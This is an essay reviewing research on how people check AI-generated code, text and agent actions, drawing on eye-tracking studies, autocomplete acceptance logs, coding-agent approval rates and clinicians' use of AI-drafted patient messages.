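A fixation shows that someone's eyes were on a token long enough to take it in. Psychologists associate the length of the first fixation with recognising a word, and the total fixation time with understanding it. Neither measure shows whether the person thought the code was correct, and a short look can mean that the code was easy to read. *GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) relied on the link between fixation length and reading difficulty. When a developer's fixations on a messy piece of code averaged more than 241 milliseconds, the software prompted Copilot to improve the code, noting that it might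 be complex or ambiguous.

Easier code probably doesn't explain Al Madi's result. Five programmers who didn't know where the code came from rated the Copilot code no more readable than the rest. The amount of code is a more serious problem. Over equal periods, students produced 19 lines on average with Copilot, compared with 11 when they typed and 15 when they watched. With more code to look at in the same time, students would spend less time on each token even if they were just as careful.

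The result may also be less firm than the statistical tests make it look. A six-millisecond difference in the first fixation was highly significant with only 15 people, probably because the tests treated each token as a separate observation.

Working with a human partner is also very different from chat-and-copy. In a human pair, the driver types the code and sees each token as it goes in, and the navigator's job is to look for mistakes. Someone with a chat panel does neither, because the AI has written the code and nobody has asked them to watch for errors. The study therefore suggests that people look less closely at each piece of code when they work with an AI than with a person, but it can't show whether the AI's place on the screen affects this.

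### Knowing that AI wrote the code

Once a user accepts an in-place edit, the text often carries no sign that a model wrote it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing that a model wrote code affects how well people find errors in it. They gave 28 people, most of them students, three Java projects containing faulty code from Copilot. In one project, a zoo management program, Copilot had given a lion feathers. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and didn't tell the others where it came from.

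| | Told about Copilot | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% |
| Total fixation time per task | 254 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 |

With 12 errors and 14 people in each group, the percentages correspond to about 97 fixes against 75. The informed group did better on eight errors, equally well on three and worse on one. In the other group, 11 of the 14 said afterwards that they hadn't realised an AI had written the code.

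Everyone in this experiment knew that the code might need repairs, but even the participants who knew it came from an AI left more than 40% of the errors in place. Some participants may have noticed an error but run out of time, since each project had a 20-minute limit. Still, those who knew the code came from an AI looked at it for longer and fixed more errors than the others. This is a reason to expect people to check less and miss more errors when they can't tell in-place edits from the user's own work, especially if the user returns to the file a week later or hands it to a colleague.

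Experienced programmers also look longer at code with an AI label. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT or Copilot came out, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for only some participants. Participants fixated longer on code when it had the label, up to 60% longer when the code was complex.

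The "same scrutiny" in the title refers to the distance the eyes jumped between fixations. Short jumps suggest detailed reading and long ones suggest skimming, and the label made little difference to their length. Khojah and colleagues put faults into the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so the study doesn't show whether the extra time helped. Tang and colleagues' results suggest it might. So does an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues cite, where people who fixated longer on faulty code found more bugs. But people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong.

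The label identifying the code as AI-written came with highlighting, which attracts the eye, and with the request that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that request in their review, some of them as a list of requirements to check the code against. A chat panel normally keeps the request on the screen above the answer. With autocomplete there is usually no written request, and an agent's edits may be in a different window from the instructions. If seeing the request helps people check the code, chat-and-copy would have a small advantage unrelated to copying.

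Reviewers can spend less time looking at code and still check it well. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to its tests when the code was labeled as machine-written. An eye tracker aimed only at the code would have recorded less attention, even though reading the tests may be the better way to find out whether the code works.

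### Code that appears all at once

Chat assistants usually reveal code piece by piece as the model produces it, while inline suggestions tend to appear all at once. This difference alone can change how people read. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) had 53 people read three short Java programs for up to 34 seconds each. One program appeared all at once, another character by character, and a third in an order that showed the outline of each part before its details. The researchers analysed gaze data from 44 participants.

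When the code appeared all at once rather than gradually, people made more but shorter fixations, moved their eyes further between them and went back to earlier lines more often. Seven people said they were ready to move on before the time was up, whereas everybody stayed to the end when the code appeared gradually. One participant said that with complete code they "jump around more and notice details less".

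The experiment does not show that this is weaker scrutiny. Participants scored close to the maximum on quizzes about the code regardless of how it had appeared, so the quizzes could not have revealed much difference in understanding. Experienced programmers also tend to jump around when they read code. The programs had no planted errors, and participants could not accept, reject or edit anything.

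Chat panels probably don't slow readers down the way the experiment did, either. Su and colleagues revealed one token every 200 to 340 milliseconds so that people could follow. They note that GPT-5 models produce about 99 tokens a second, 20 to 34 times as fast. In interviews, 60% of participants said that when an assistant's speed doesn't suit them, they wait for the code to finish before they read it. They would then be reading a complete chat reply, just as they would a complete inline suggestion.

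An eye-tracking comparison of the two interfaces would therefore have to show the text at the same speed in both. The equipment is becoming easier to get. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the code-editor maker JetBrains that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate what a developer looks at and for how long. One part records work in the editor and another records conversations with an assistant in the browser, so researchers could follow the same person's gaze in both.

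### Accepting first and checking later

Two years before their experiment with autocomplete and chat, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied when people check code suggestions (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2022). Twenty-one programmers worked on a small task with Copilot's autocomplete for about 12 minutes on average. Straight afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session, cut into short segments, and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. The labels showed what the programmers were doing during pauses, when a log records nothing.

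Programmers using autocomplete spent 22.4% of the average session, or nearly three minutes, thinking about and verifying its suggestions. They spent more time on this than on any other activity, including writing new code (14%).

Participants did some of this judging after they had pressed Tab. They accepted about 350 suggestions, and labelled 61 segments as "deferring thought", meaning that they had accepted a suggestion without fully checking it but planned to check it later. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's normal colours instead of grey, and others were waiting for the rest of the code. In one example, Copilot suggested a program line by line, and nobody could have judged one early line when it appeared because it relied on a calculation that Copilot had not yet written. The suggestions that participants put off checking were not significantly longer than those they checked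 before accepting.

| Average checking time per accepted suggestion | Before accepting only | Including later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred suggestions | 3.25 seconds | 15.21 seconds |
| Suggestions checked before accepting | 3.96 seconds | 7.03 seconds |

Logging only up to the Tab keypress would have left out nearly four-fifths of the checking of deferred suggestions. People who accept text too quickly to have read it may still read it later.

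Participants also edited accepted suggestions more often when they had deferred checking them (53%) than when they had checked them first (18%). This is direct evidence on whether easy editing becomes an excuse for not checking. People do postpone the check, but in this study they often came back to it.

It is less clear how often participants never returned to suggestions they had deferred. They went straight on to verify them 53.2% of the time, and in the other cases they may have checked later or not at all. They also had good reasons to return, because the task lasted only a few minutes and the code had to work. By contrast, a letter to a hospital board can still be sent if the manager forgets to go back and check a figure.

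Mozannar and colleagues did not record which suggestions were wrong, so we can't calculate what share of the errors participants caught from the time they spent verifying. More than half of the participants had never used Copilot before, and they may have been more cautious or more curious than regular users. The study used a version of Copilot from August 2022. Today's agents can produce many files at once, which leaves much more to check after the code is in place.

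### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues had nineteen people write a post about social media with slanted autocomplete, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Each person then watched a replay of their session with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. The assistants ran on GPT-3 models, which are now very old.

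Bhat and colleagues used the interviews to develop a three-stage model they call reactive writing. In reactive writing, writers begin by judging the AI's text and add their own ideas in response to it, whereas they usually begin by searching their memory for something to say.

The researchers call the opening stage attention capture. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, and writers use such pauses to plan their next sentence. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Another, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

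In the next stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the text. Participants mostly kept it if they broadly agreed with it, even when they would not have made the point themselves. For some, it was enough that the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". They also accepted text because it was well written or because judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. One participant thought the vocabulary made the text sound like the work of somebody who had researched the subject. This shows how fluent prose could make people miss errors, but it doesn't prove that it does.

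In post-hoc personalisation, writers adapt the AI's text after accepting it. They shortened sentences, swapped in words they used more often and added examples from their own lives. Some edits changed the meaning, as when a participant who had accepted "overall, social media is good for society" deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. Usually, though, the edits kept the AI's main idea. One writer said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently."

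Participants felt in control throughout, largely because they could always change the text later. One noticed in the replay that the post had moved away from a neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could always have taken the text back. The programmers studied by Mozannar and colleagues often did make such changes, but for these writers, the option alone may have been enough to make them feel in control.

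Trust could also reduce how much people read. One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". Another described a similar change. A few agreeable sentences seem to have been enough for them to trust the assistant. But three of the 19 became increasingly annoyed with it because its opinions or style didn't match their own.

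### More time spent judging

The logs show that autocomplete saved writers less time than the amount of accepted text would suggest. On average, people with autocomplete took about 31% of their text from the AI but spent only about 7.5% less time writing, finishing in about 249 seconds compared with 269 for those who wrote alone.

Judging the suggestions seems to have used up some of the time saved on typing. A suggestion stayed on the screen only while the writer wasn't typing, and people with autocomplete saw suggestions for about 110 seconds in total. Bhat and colleagues calculated, from the pauses of people who wrote without it, that suggestions would have been on their screens for 72 seconds. They estimated from this that writers with autocomplete spent at least 37 to 42 extra seconds evaluating suggestions, or about a sixth of the session.

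The estimate could be too low if writers also judged suggestions during pauses they would have made anyway, or too high if they spent some of the extra time waiting for a suggestion, rereading their own text or thinking about something else.

The comparison is with people who had no AI, so it doesn't show that in-place editing makes people more careful than chat does. People using a chat panel would also have to spend time reading its replies.

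The logs also provide evidence that suggestions influence the text writers compose themselves. The odds that a person wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion about it. Part of this link probably exists because autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed, so someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than those who wrote alone, and people with the positive one wrote more about connections around the world.

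### "Do I agree?" and "Is it true?"

According to Bhat and colleagues, autocomplete changes the writer's question from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Neither question is about whether the text is true, and that matters more for catching errors than how long the writer spends on it.

These participants were writing opinions, so it was reasonable for them to judge suggestions by whether they agreed with them. Doing so also keeps out some false statements. One participant rejected a suggestion because they had no personal experience of what it described, and another because it was "not the thing I experienced". But people can only apply this test to what they already know. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong". This participant judged whether the criticisms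 were true from general knowledge, without looking anything up.

The manager can agree that waiting times "fell by 41%" because they did fall. Thinking about the sentence for longer won't reveal that the number is wrong unless the manager remembers the real one or opens the records.

In the model of when checking is worthwhile, asking "Do I agree?" has a high d for claims that contradict what the user believes and a d close to zero for plausible details. Spending longer on the same test doesn't help much. At the normal reading speeds Su and colleagues cite, 175 to 300 words a minute, a user can read 117 to 200 words in 40 seconds, but can seldom find a source and compare it with the text in that time.

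Programmers have a similar habit of checking whether the code runs. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants ran their programs about 7.5 times per task and used the debugger, which steps through a program, about 2.4 times. Running the program is a better test than agreement because it can contradict what the programmer believes. But it misses anything that doesn't affect the output, such as many security flaws.

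A person reading a chat reply can also ask only whether they agree with it. But an autocomplete suggestion appears in the middle of a thought, and the writer can respond to it with one key. Someone who types a question into a chat panel has at least decided to stop writing and read an answer, though these studies did not measure whether they are then more likely to look up a figure.

The distinction also affects how to read the logs. Suppose the manager pauses over the suggested sentence for eight seconds, accepts it, and changes "fell" to "dropped". The pause and the edit would both look like scrutiny in the log, but the 41% figure for waiting times would still be in the letter to the board.

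## What acceptance rates of code assistants show

Published acceptance rates for code assistants range from 10% for an early autocomplete tool to 97% for a current agent's actions. The two rates measure different things, and neither was published with a count of how many suggestions were wrong.

### What counts as shown, accepted and kept

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) describe how GitHub, their employer, measured Copilot's autocomplete. GitHub first counts opportunities, which are moments when a completion might be useful because, for example, the cursor isn't in the middle of a word. Copilot then requests code from the model, but abandons the request if the programmer moves on before the answer arrives. Other rules determine how much of the answer to display. The acceptance rate includes only completions that appear on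 the screen.

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how many accepted completions were still in the file after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. One version required the code to be identical, and another allowed changes to less than a third of it. Neither shows whether the code was correct. If a programmer never notices an error, the faulty completion stays in the file and scores as well as a correct one. The looser version can also hide a correction. Changing "41%" to "14%" alters two of the 57 characters in the sentence about the clinic, so the sentence would count as "mostly unchanged" even though the manager had fixed its only error.

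Several design choices, such as the length of suggestions, can change the acceptance rate without any change in how users behave. Suppose a programmer wants only the first line of a three-line suggestion. If the tool offers all three lines together, the programmer rejects them and types the first line by hand, for a rate of 0%. If it offers one line at a time, the programmer accepts the first and rejects the second, which produces the same file but a rate of 50%.

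The acceptance rate also depends on how long the software waits before showing a suggestion. In Agarwal and colleagues' writing experiment, writers typed straight past 60% of suggestions. If the software had waited half a second longer, it would have shown few of these, and the acceptance rate would have been about 30% instead of 12.3%, assuming that people still accepted the same suggestions.

Filtering can have an even larger effect. For example, an assistant might make 1,000 suggestions, and a model might predict which ones a programmer is likely to want.

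| | Strong suggestions | Weak suggestions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 15% | 27% |
| Wrong | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Wrong but accepted | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the company hides the weak suggestions, the acceptance rate rises from 27% to 45%, even though the programmer still catches three-quarters of the errors. If the programmer then becomes careless and catches only half of the errors in the strong suggestions, the rate rises only to 47.5%. A company tracking this rate would therefore see a much larger change from adjusting its filter than from its users checking less carefully.

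### Early figures for autocomplete

Ziegler and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 27% for Copilot in early 2022. They compared it with 10% for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier Microsoft tool, and thought the gap might come from differences in completion type or interface design. Among Copilot users, the rate also seemed to vary with the programming language and the time of day.

Researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 Copilot users and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of logs to find out which usage figures matched people's sense of their own productivity. People with higher acceptance rates tended to rate themselves as more productive. The correlation was 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. Acceptance rate still predicted the ratings better than any measure of how long the code stayed in the file.

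Ziegler and colleagues concluded that acceptance rates are suitable for coarse monitoring of an assistant. This gives a company some reason to treat a falling rate as a sign that users are less happy with the tool. The result provides little evidence about how carefully users check suggestions, because someone who accepts them without reading them may feel very productive.

### Experienced developers in the METR trial

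People can also be badly wrong about how productive they are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, mostly Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

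The developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. This figure isn't comparable with Copilot's 27%, because Cursor's chat and agent could write much more at once than a completion. The researchers collected counts of suggested and accepted lines, so the 44% figure may be a share of lines rather than of separate edits. It also leaves out three developers who used their own Cursor accounts.

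The developers often kept working on the code after accepting it. All of them said they modified AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three-quarters said they read every line. In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

These developers seem more careful than the students in Al Madi's eye-tracking study, who accepted Copilot's code with little inspection. They knew their projects well and expected another developer to review whatever they submitted. But they misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, so they may also have misjudged how much code they read. METR (2026) itself cited this gap as a reason for caution about a later survey on productivity. Nobody graded the code the developers accepted or rejected, so the trial can't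 show how many errors they caught. After a colleague's review, they spent an average of 15 more minutes working when AI was allowed and 9 when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. They considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks for this reason.

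The update gives no acceptance rates, and neither does METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a November pilot that compared how fast people worked with two Claude models. But the update does report that some developers now run several agents at once or do unrelated work while an agent is busy. In Parasuraman and Manzey's review, competing tasks of this kind made people complacent.

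### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one software company to show what can happen to AI code after its author accepts it. The study covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project, usually for a colleague to review first. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

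Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimated that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase affected all developers at about the same time, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. As He and colleagues say, this is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But this measure does not count errors that nobody has noticed, errors that developers fix with a new change, or code that works but is hard to maintain.

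Rapid growth in the number of changes can also make the revert rate too low. Suppose developers make 100 changes in one month and 150 in the next, and in the second month they reverse two of the first month's changes. Dividing those two reverts by the second month's 150 changes gives a rate of 1.3%, although 2% of the first month's changes were reversed.

Counting bug fixes would catch some of the problems that counting reverts misses. The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests at the same level of AI use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but they could match fixes to that code only by project, not by file.

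Review changed much more than the revert rate did.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Over roughly the same period, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by a factor of 1.5. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. Of these, the number that no human had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. People did more reviewing in total, but it covered a smaller share of the code.

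A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also don't seem to have checked AI code less carefully than other code. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and were no less likely to get a human review. The drop in coverage probably came from the large volume of code and the company's decision to send more of it through automated review.

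The study covers checks by colleagues, not by the person who accepted the AI's edits. Developers at this company switched from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the same months that output grew, so the records can't show whether either tool made authors check less.

### Approving an agent's work automatically

Users can approve each file edit or command an agent proposes, or let it proceed without asking. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

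Automatic approval becomes more common with experience, but growing trust may not be the only reason. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, and Anthropic noted that some users may simply have changed this to suit their preferences. Users also reach their 750th session months after their first, by which time they may have a better model. Those who disliked working with an agent may have given up long before then.

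Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and begun watching for trouble instead. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users gave the agent much more freedom but did not intervene much more often. Interruptions are also an uncertain sign of error-checking, because people sometimes interrupt to change their instructions.

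Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Resilient Cyber had given an earlier figure of 93%, though the two may not measure the same thing. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and these sessions don't count toward the 97%. If the least careful users all switched to automatic approval, the approval rate among the remaining users could fall even as people checked less overall.

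Most requests are probably for routine, safe commands, so even careful users would have a high approval rate. Suppose 1,000 requests include five dangerous ones. A user who refuses all five and 25 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. If that user had approved the five dangerous ones, the rate would be 97.5%.

To find out whether people read approval requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

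This is much better evidence than the 97%, because the researchers knew which request was wrong. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on four of its subscription plans.

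A user who approves a coding agent's actions without reading them may still check the code before keeping it, for example by letting the agent edit twenty files unsupervised and then reading the whole diff. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about both habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That gap is too small to show a real difference.

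An unread approval is therefore a poor guide to whether someone reads the code. But Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. All of these findings rely on self-reports.

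Some users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports. In 31, the request contained too little information, for example naming a script without showing what it would do. Because the researchers started from reports of trouble, these numbers don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

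### Better models or less checking?

A rising acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions have improved or that users have stopped looking. The arithmetic shows why the rate can't distinguish the two. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, r is the share of right suggestions that the user accepts and k is the catch rate, then

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × r + e × (1 − k)

The table applies this to 200 suggestions, with the user accepting 75% of the right ones throughout.

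| | At first | Better model | Less checking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 75% | 42% | 25% |
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 15 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

Acceptance rises from 60% to 70% with either a better model or less checking, but the careless user keeps seven times as many errors. In the last column, the model makes a third as many errors and the user catches a third as large a share of them. Acceptance is highest in this case, but the user keeps the same number of errors as at the start.

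There is good evidence that better models explain part of the change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that, within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It isn't careless to step in less often because the agent needs less help. The tasks probably didn't get easier. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task had risen by about 25%.

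Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may want to change a plan for many reasons other than errors, and there are far fewer plans than commands. But the gap suggests that the same people can be selective when a decision seems worth their time. In the model of when checking is worthwhile, a bad plan has a high L, the harm from missing an error, while a routine command seems to have a low L and a very low p, the chance that it is wrong.

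The experiment with the paid testers provides the strongest evidence for less checking. Their refusal rate fell within a single session, too quickly for a better model to explain the drop, and the commands were dangerous whether the session was long or short. The testers who answered more than 50 requests may have been different from the rest, so tiredness or habit might not explain the whole drop. The decline in review at He and colleagues' company also suggests less checking, though the main cause there seems to have been too much code for too few reviewers.

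Both are probably happening, but nobody can work out the balance from acceptance logs because the logs don't record e. A company could estimate e by having experts grade a random sample of the suggestions its users saw, including rejected ones. The same grades would give the catch rate. If the company separated the results for autocomplete, chat and agent edits, it could see whether users of each miss different errors.

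## Usage records of AI-made documents and message drafts

Some records of AI-written documents and messages keep both the AI's draft and the version that a person sent, so researchers can see what people changed. These records can show more than the acceptance logs of code assistants. Much of this evidence comes from hospitals, where an AI model drafts replies to patients and staff decide what to send.

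### Documents and code made in a chat

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic studied 9,830 conversations between people and Claude on its website during one week in January 2026. A Claude model judged whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours, such as asking the AI to explain its reasoning. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, which can be a document, a program or an interactive tool.

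| What the user did | Conversations with an artifact, compared with the rest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the result in later messages | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

When people wanted a document or a program, they gave more direction but challenged the result less often. Chance probably doesn't explain the three drops, because with this many conversations the margin of error is at most about 3 points. The drop in questioning is also larger than it looks, because people refined documents and programs more often than other answers and so should have questioned them more often too. Across the whole sample, users who refined a result were 5.6 times as likely to question the model's reasoning as users who didn't.

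Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also points out that facts may matter less in these tasks, since designing a web page involves fewer facts to check than writing a legal analysis. Or users may check artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

This measure misses checks made outside the conversation, which is a serious problem. The manager might download Claude's letter to the hospital board, compare "41%" with the clinic's records and correct the figure in Word, but Anthropic's data would show no fact-checking. Someone who gets an answer in the chat has nothing to download or run, so more of their checking may happen where Anthropic can see it.

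Claude creates an artifact alongside the conversation, and users still have to copy or download it into their own files, so both groups in the comparison were using a chat rather than in-place editing. The result fits the idea that polished work discourages checking, which could also apply to a pre-filled draft, but it can't show whether people check less when the AI writes in their document.

### How AI drafts reach clinicians

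Many patients in the United States can message their doctors through an online portal. In 2023, Stanford and UC San Diego tried out AI-drafted replies, using a system from Epic, which makes health records software. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes each draft from the patient's message and selected details in their record. The clinician, who may be a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, sees the draft next to the message with two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".

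The first button turns the draft into a pre-filled reply, which the clinician edits and sends. The AI's text, including any errors, stays out of the reply until the clinician clicks this button, after which any error remains unless the clinician removes it.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

Use of AI drafts was low in the early trials. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. When a draft was available, the average clinician started with it 20% of the time. Clinicians who wrote the most replies tended to use drafts less, so about 14% of all replies with an available draft began with one. The rate varied by job, from 11% among primary-care nurses to 44% among primary-care pharmacists, though both groups were very small.

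*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), a longer study in New York, found almost the same rate. It analysed the records of 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals started with the AI draft 19.4% of the time, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital system improved its instructions to the model. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the 19.4% is presumably a share of the replies sent. In that case, only about 4% of all drafts would have been used.

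The New York staff responded slightly faster with a draft, taking a median of 331 seconds instead of 355. But according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the time they spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving.

Other hospitals have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one deployment where clinicians used 12% of the drafts and another where they used 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a later period. In the second deployment, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), by some of the same researchers, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts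 and nearly always needed to edit them.

These figures are good evidence that clinicians didn't simply accept whatever the AI drafted. Most of the time they didn't start with the draft, whereas clinicians who trusted the AI completely would have started with it every time and sent it unchanged. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, by contrast, approved nearly all the permission requests they saw.

Low use doesn't show that clinicians read the drafts closely. A clinician who always clicks "Start Blank Reply" out of habit keeps the draft's errors out of the reply without reading it, much like the writers who typed past autocomplete suggestions.

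The 2.6% may also make editing look more thorough than it was. If it is a share of all drafts, as the 17.5% seems to be, then clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged. Those may have been simple replies with nothing to correct, or clinicians may have sent them without checking.

Clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft much more often. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians in Groningen and found that 58% began with the draft. But in more than half of those, the final text had less than a 10% word match with the draft. The researchers thought some clinicians might have clicked the wrong button and then deleted everything. By a second measure of shared words, the typical overlap was 58% for replies that began with the draft and 16% for those that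 began blank, so many clinicians probably kept more than the first measure suggests. By either measure, clicking "Start with Draft" doesn't reliably show that a clinician accepted the draft.

### When clinicians read a draft

The logs also record how long clinicians spent reading and replying, which gives some idea of when they read the drafts. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) compared 52 physicians at UC San Diego, who got access to the drafts at randomly assigned times, with 70 colleagues who had no access. With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. Their replies were 17.9% longer, but the time they took to write them didn't change significantly.

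In the group that got drafts first, the median reading time rose only from 26 seconds to 31, which is weak evidence of closer scrutiny. Two drafts printed in the paper, of 103 and 160 words, would take about 20 and 32 seconds to read even at 300 words a minute. Physicians therefore seem to have decided about many drafts before reading them to the end. However, they may have read the rest after clicking, when the log counted the time as writing, and some messages had no draft.

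The Groningen figures support this. The table covers replies in which clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft.

| Draft | Median length | Median time before clicking | Median time from clicking to sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 34 words | 56 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Medium | 53 words | 53 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Long | 100 words | 55 seconds | 145 seconds |

Clinicians took no longer to choose a long draft than a short one, and that time also included reading the patient's message. If they read the long drafts carefully, they must have done so mostly after choosing them. Programmers using Copilot similarly accepted its code first and checked it later. But the time after clinicians chose a draft also includes writing, so we can't tell from it how long they spent checking.

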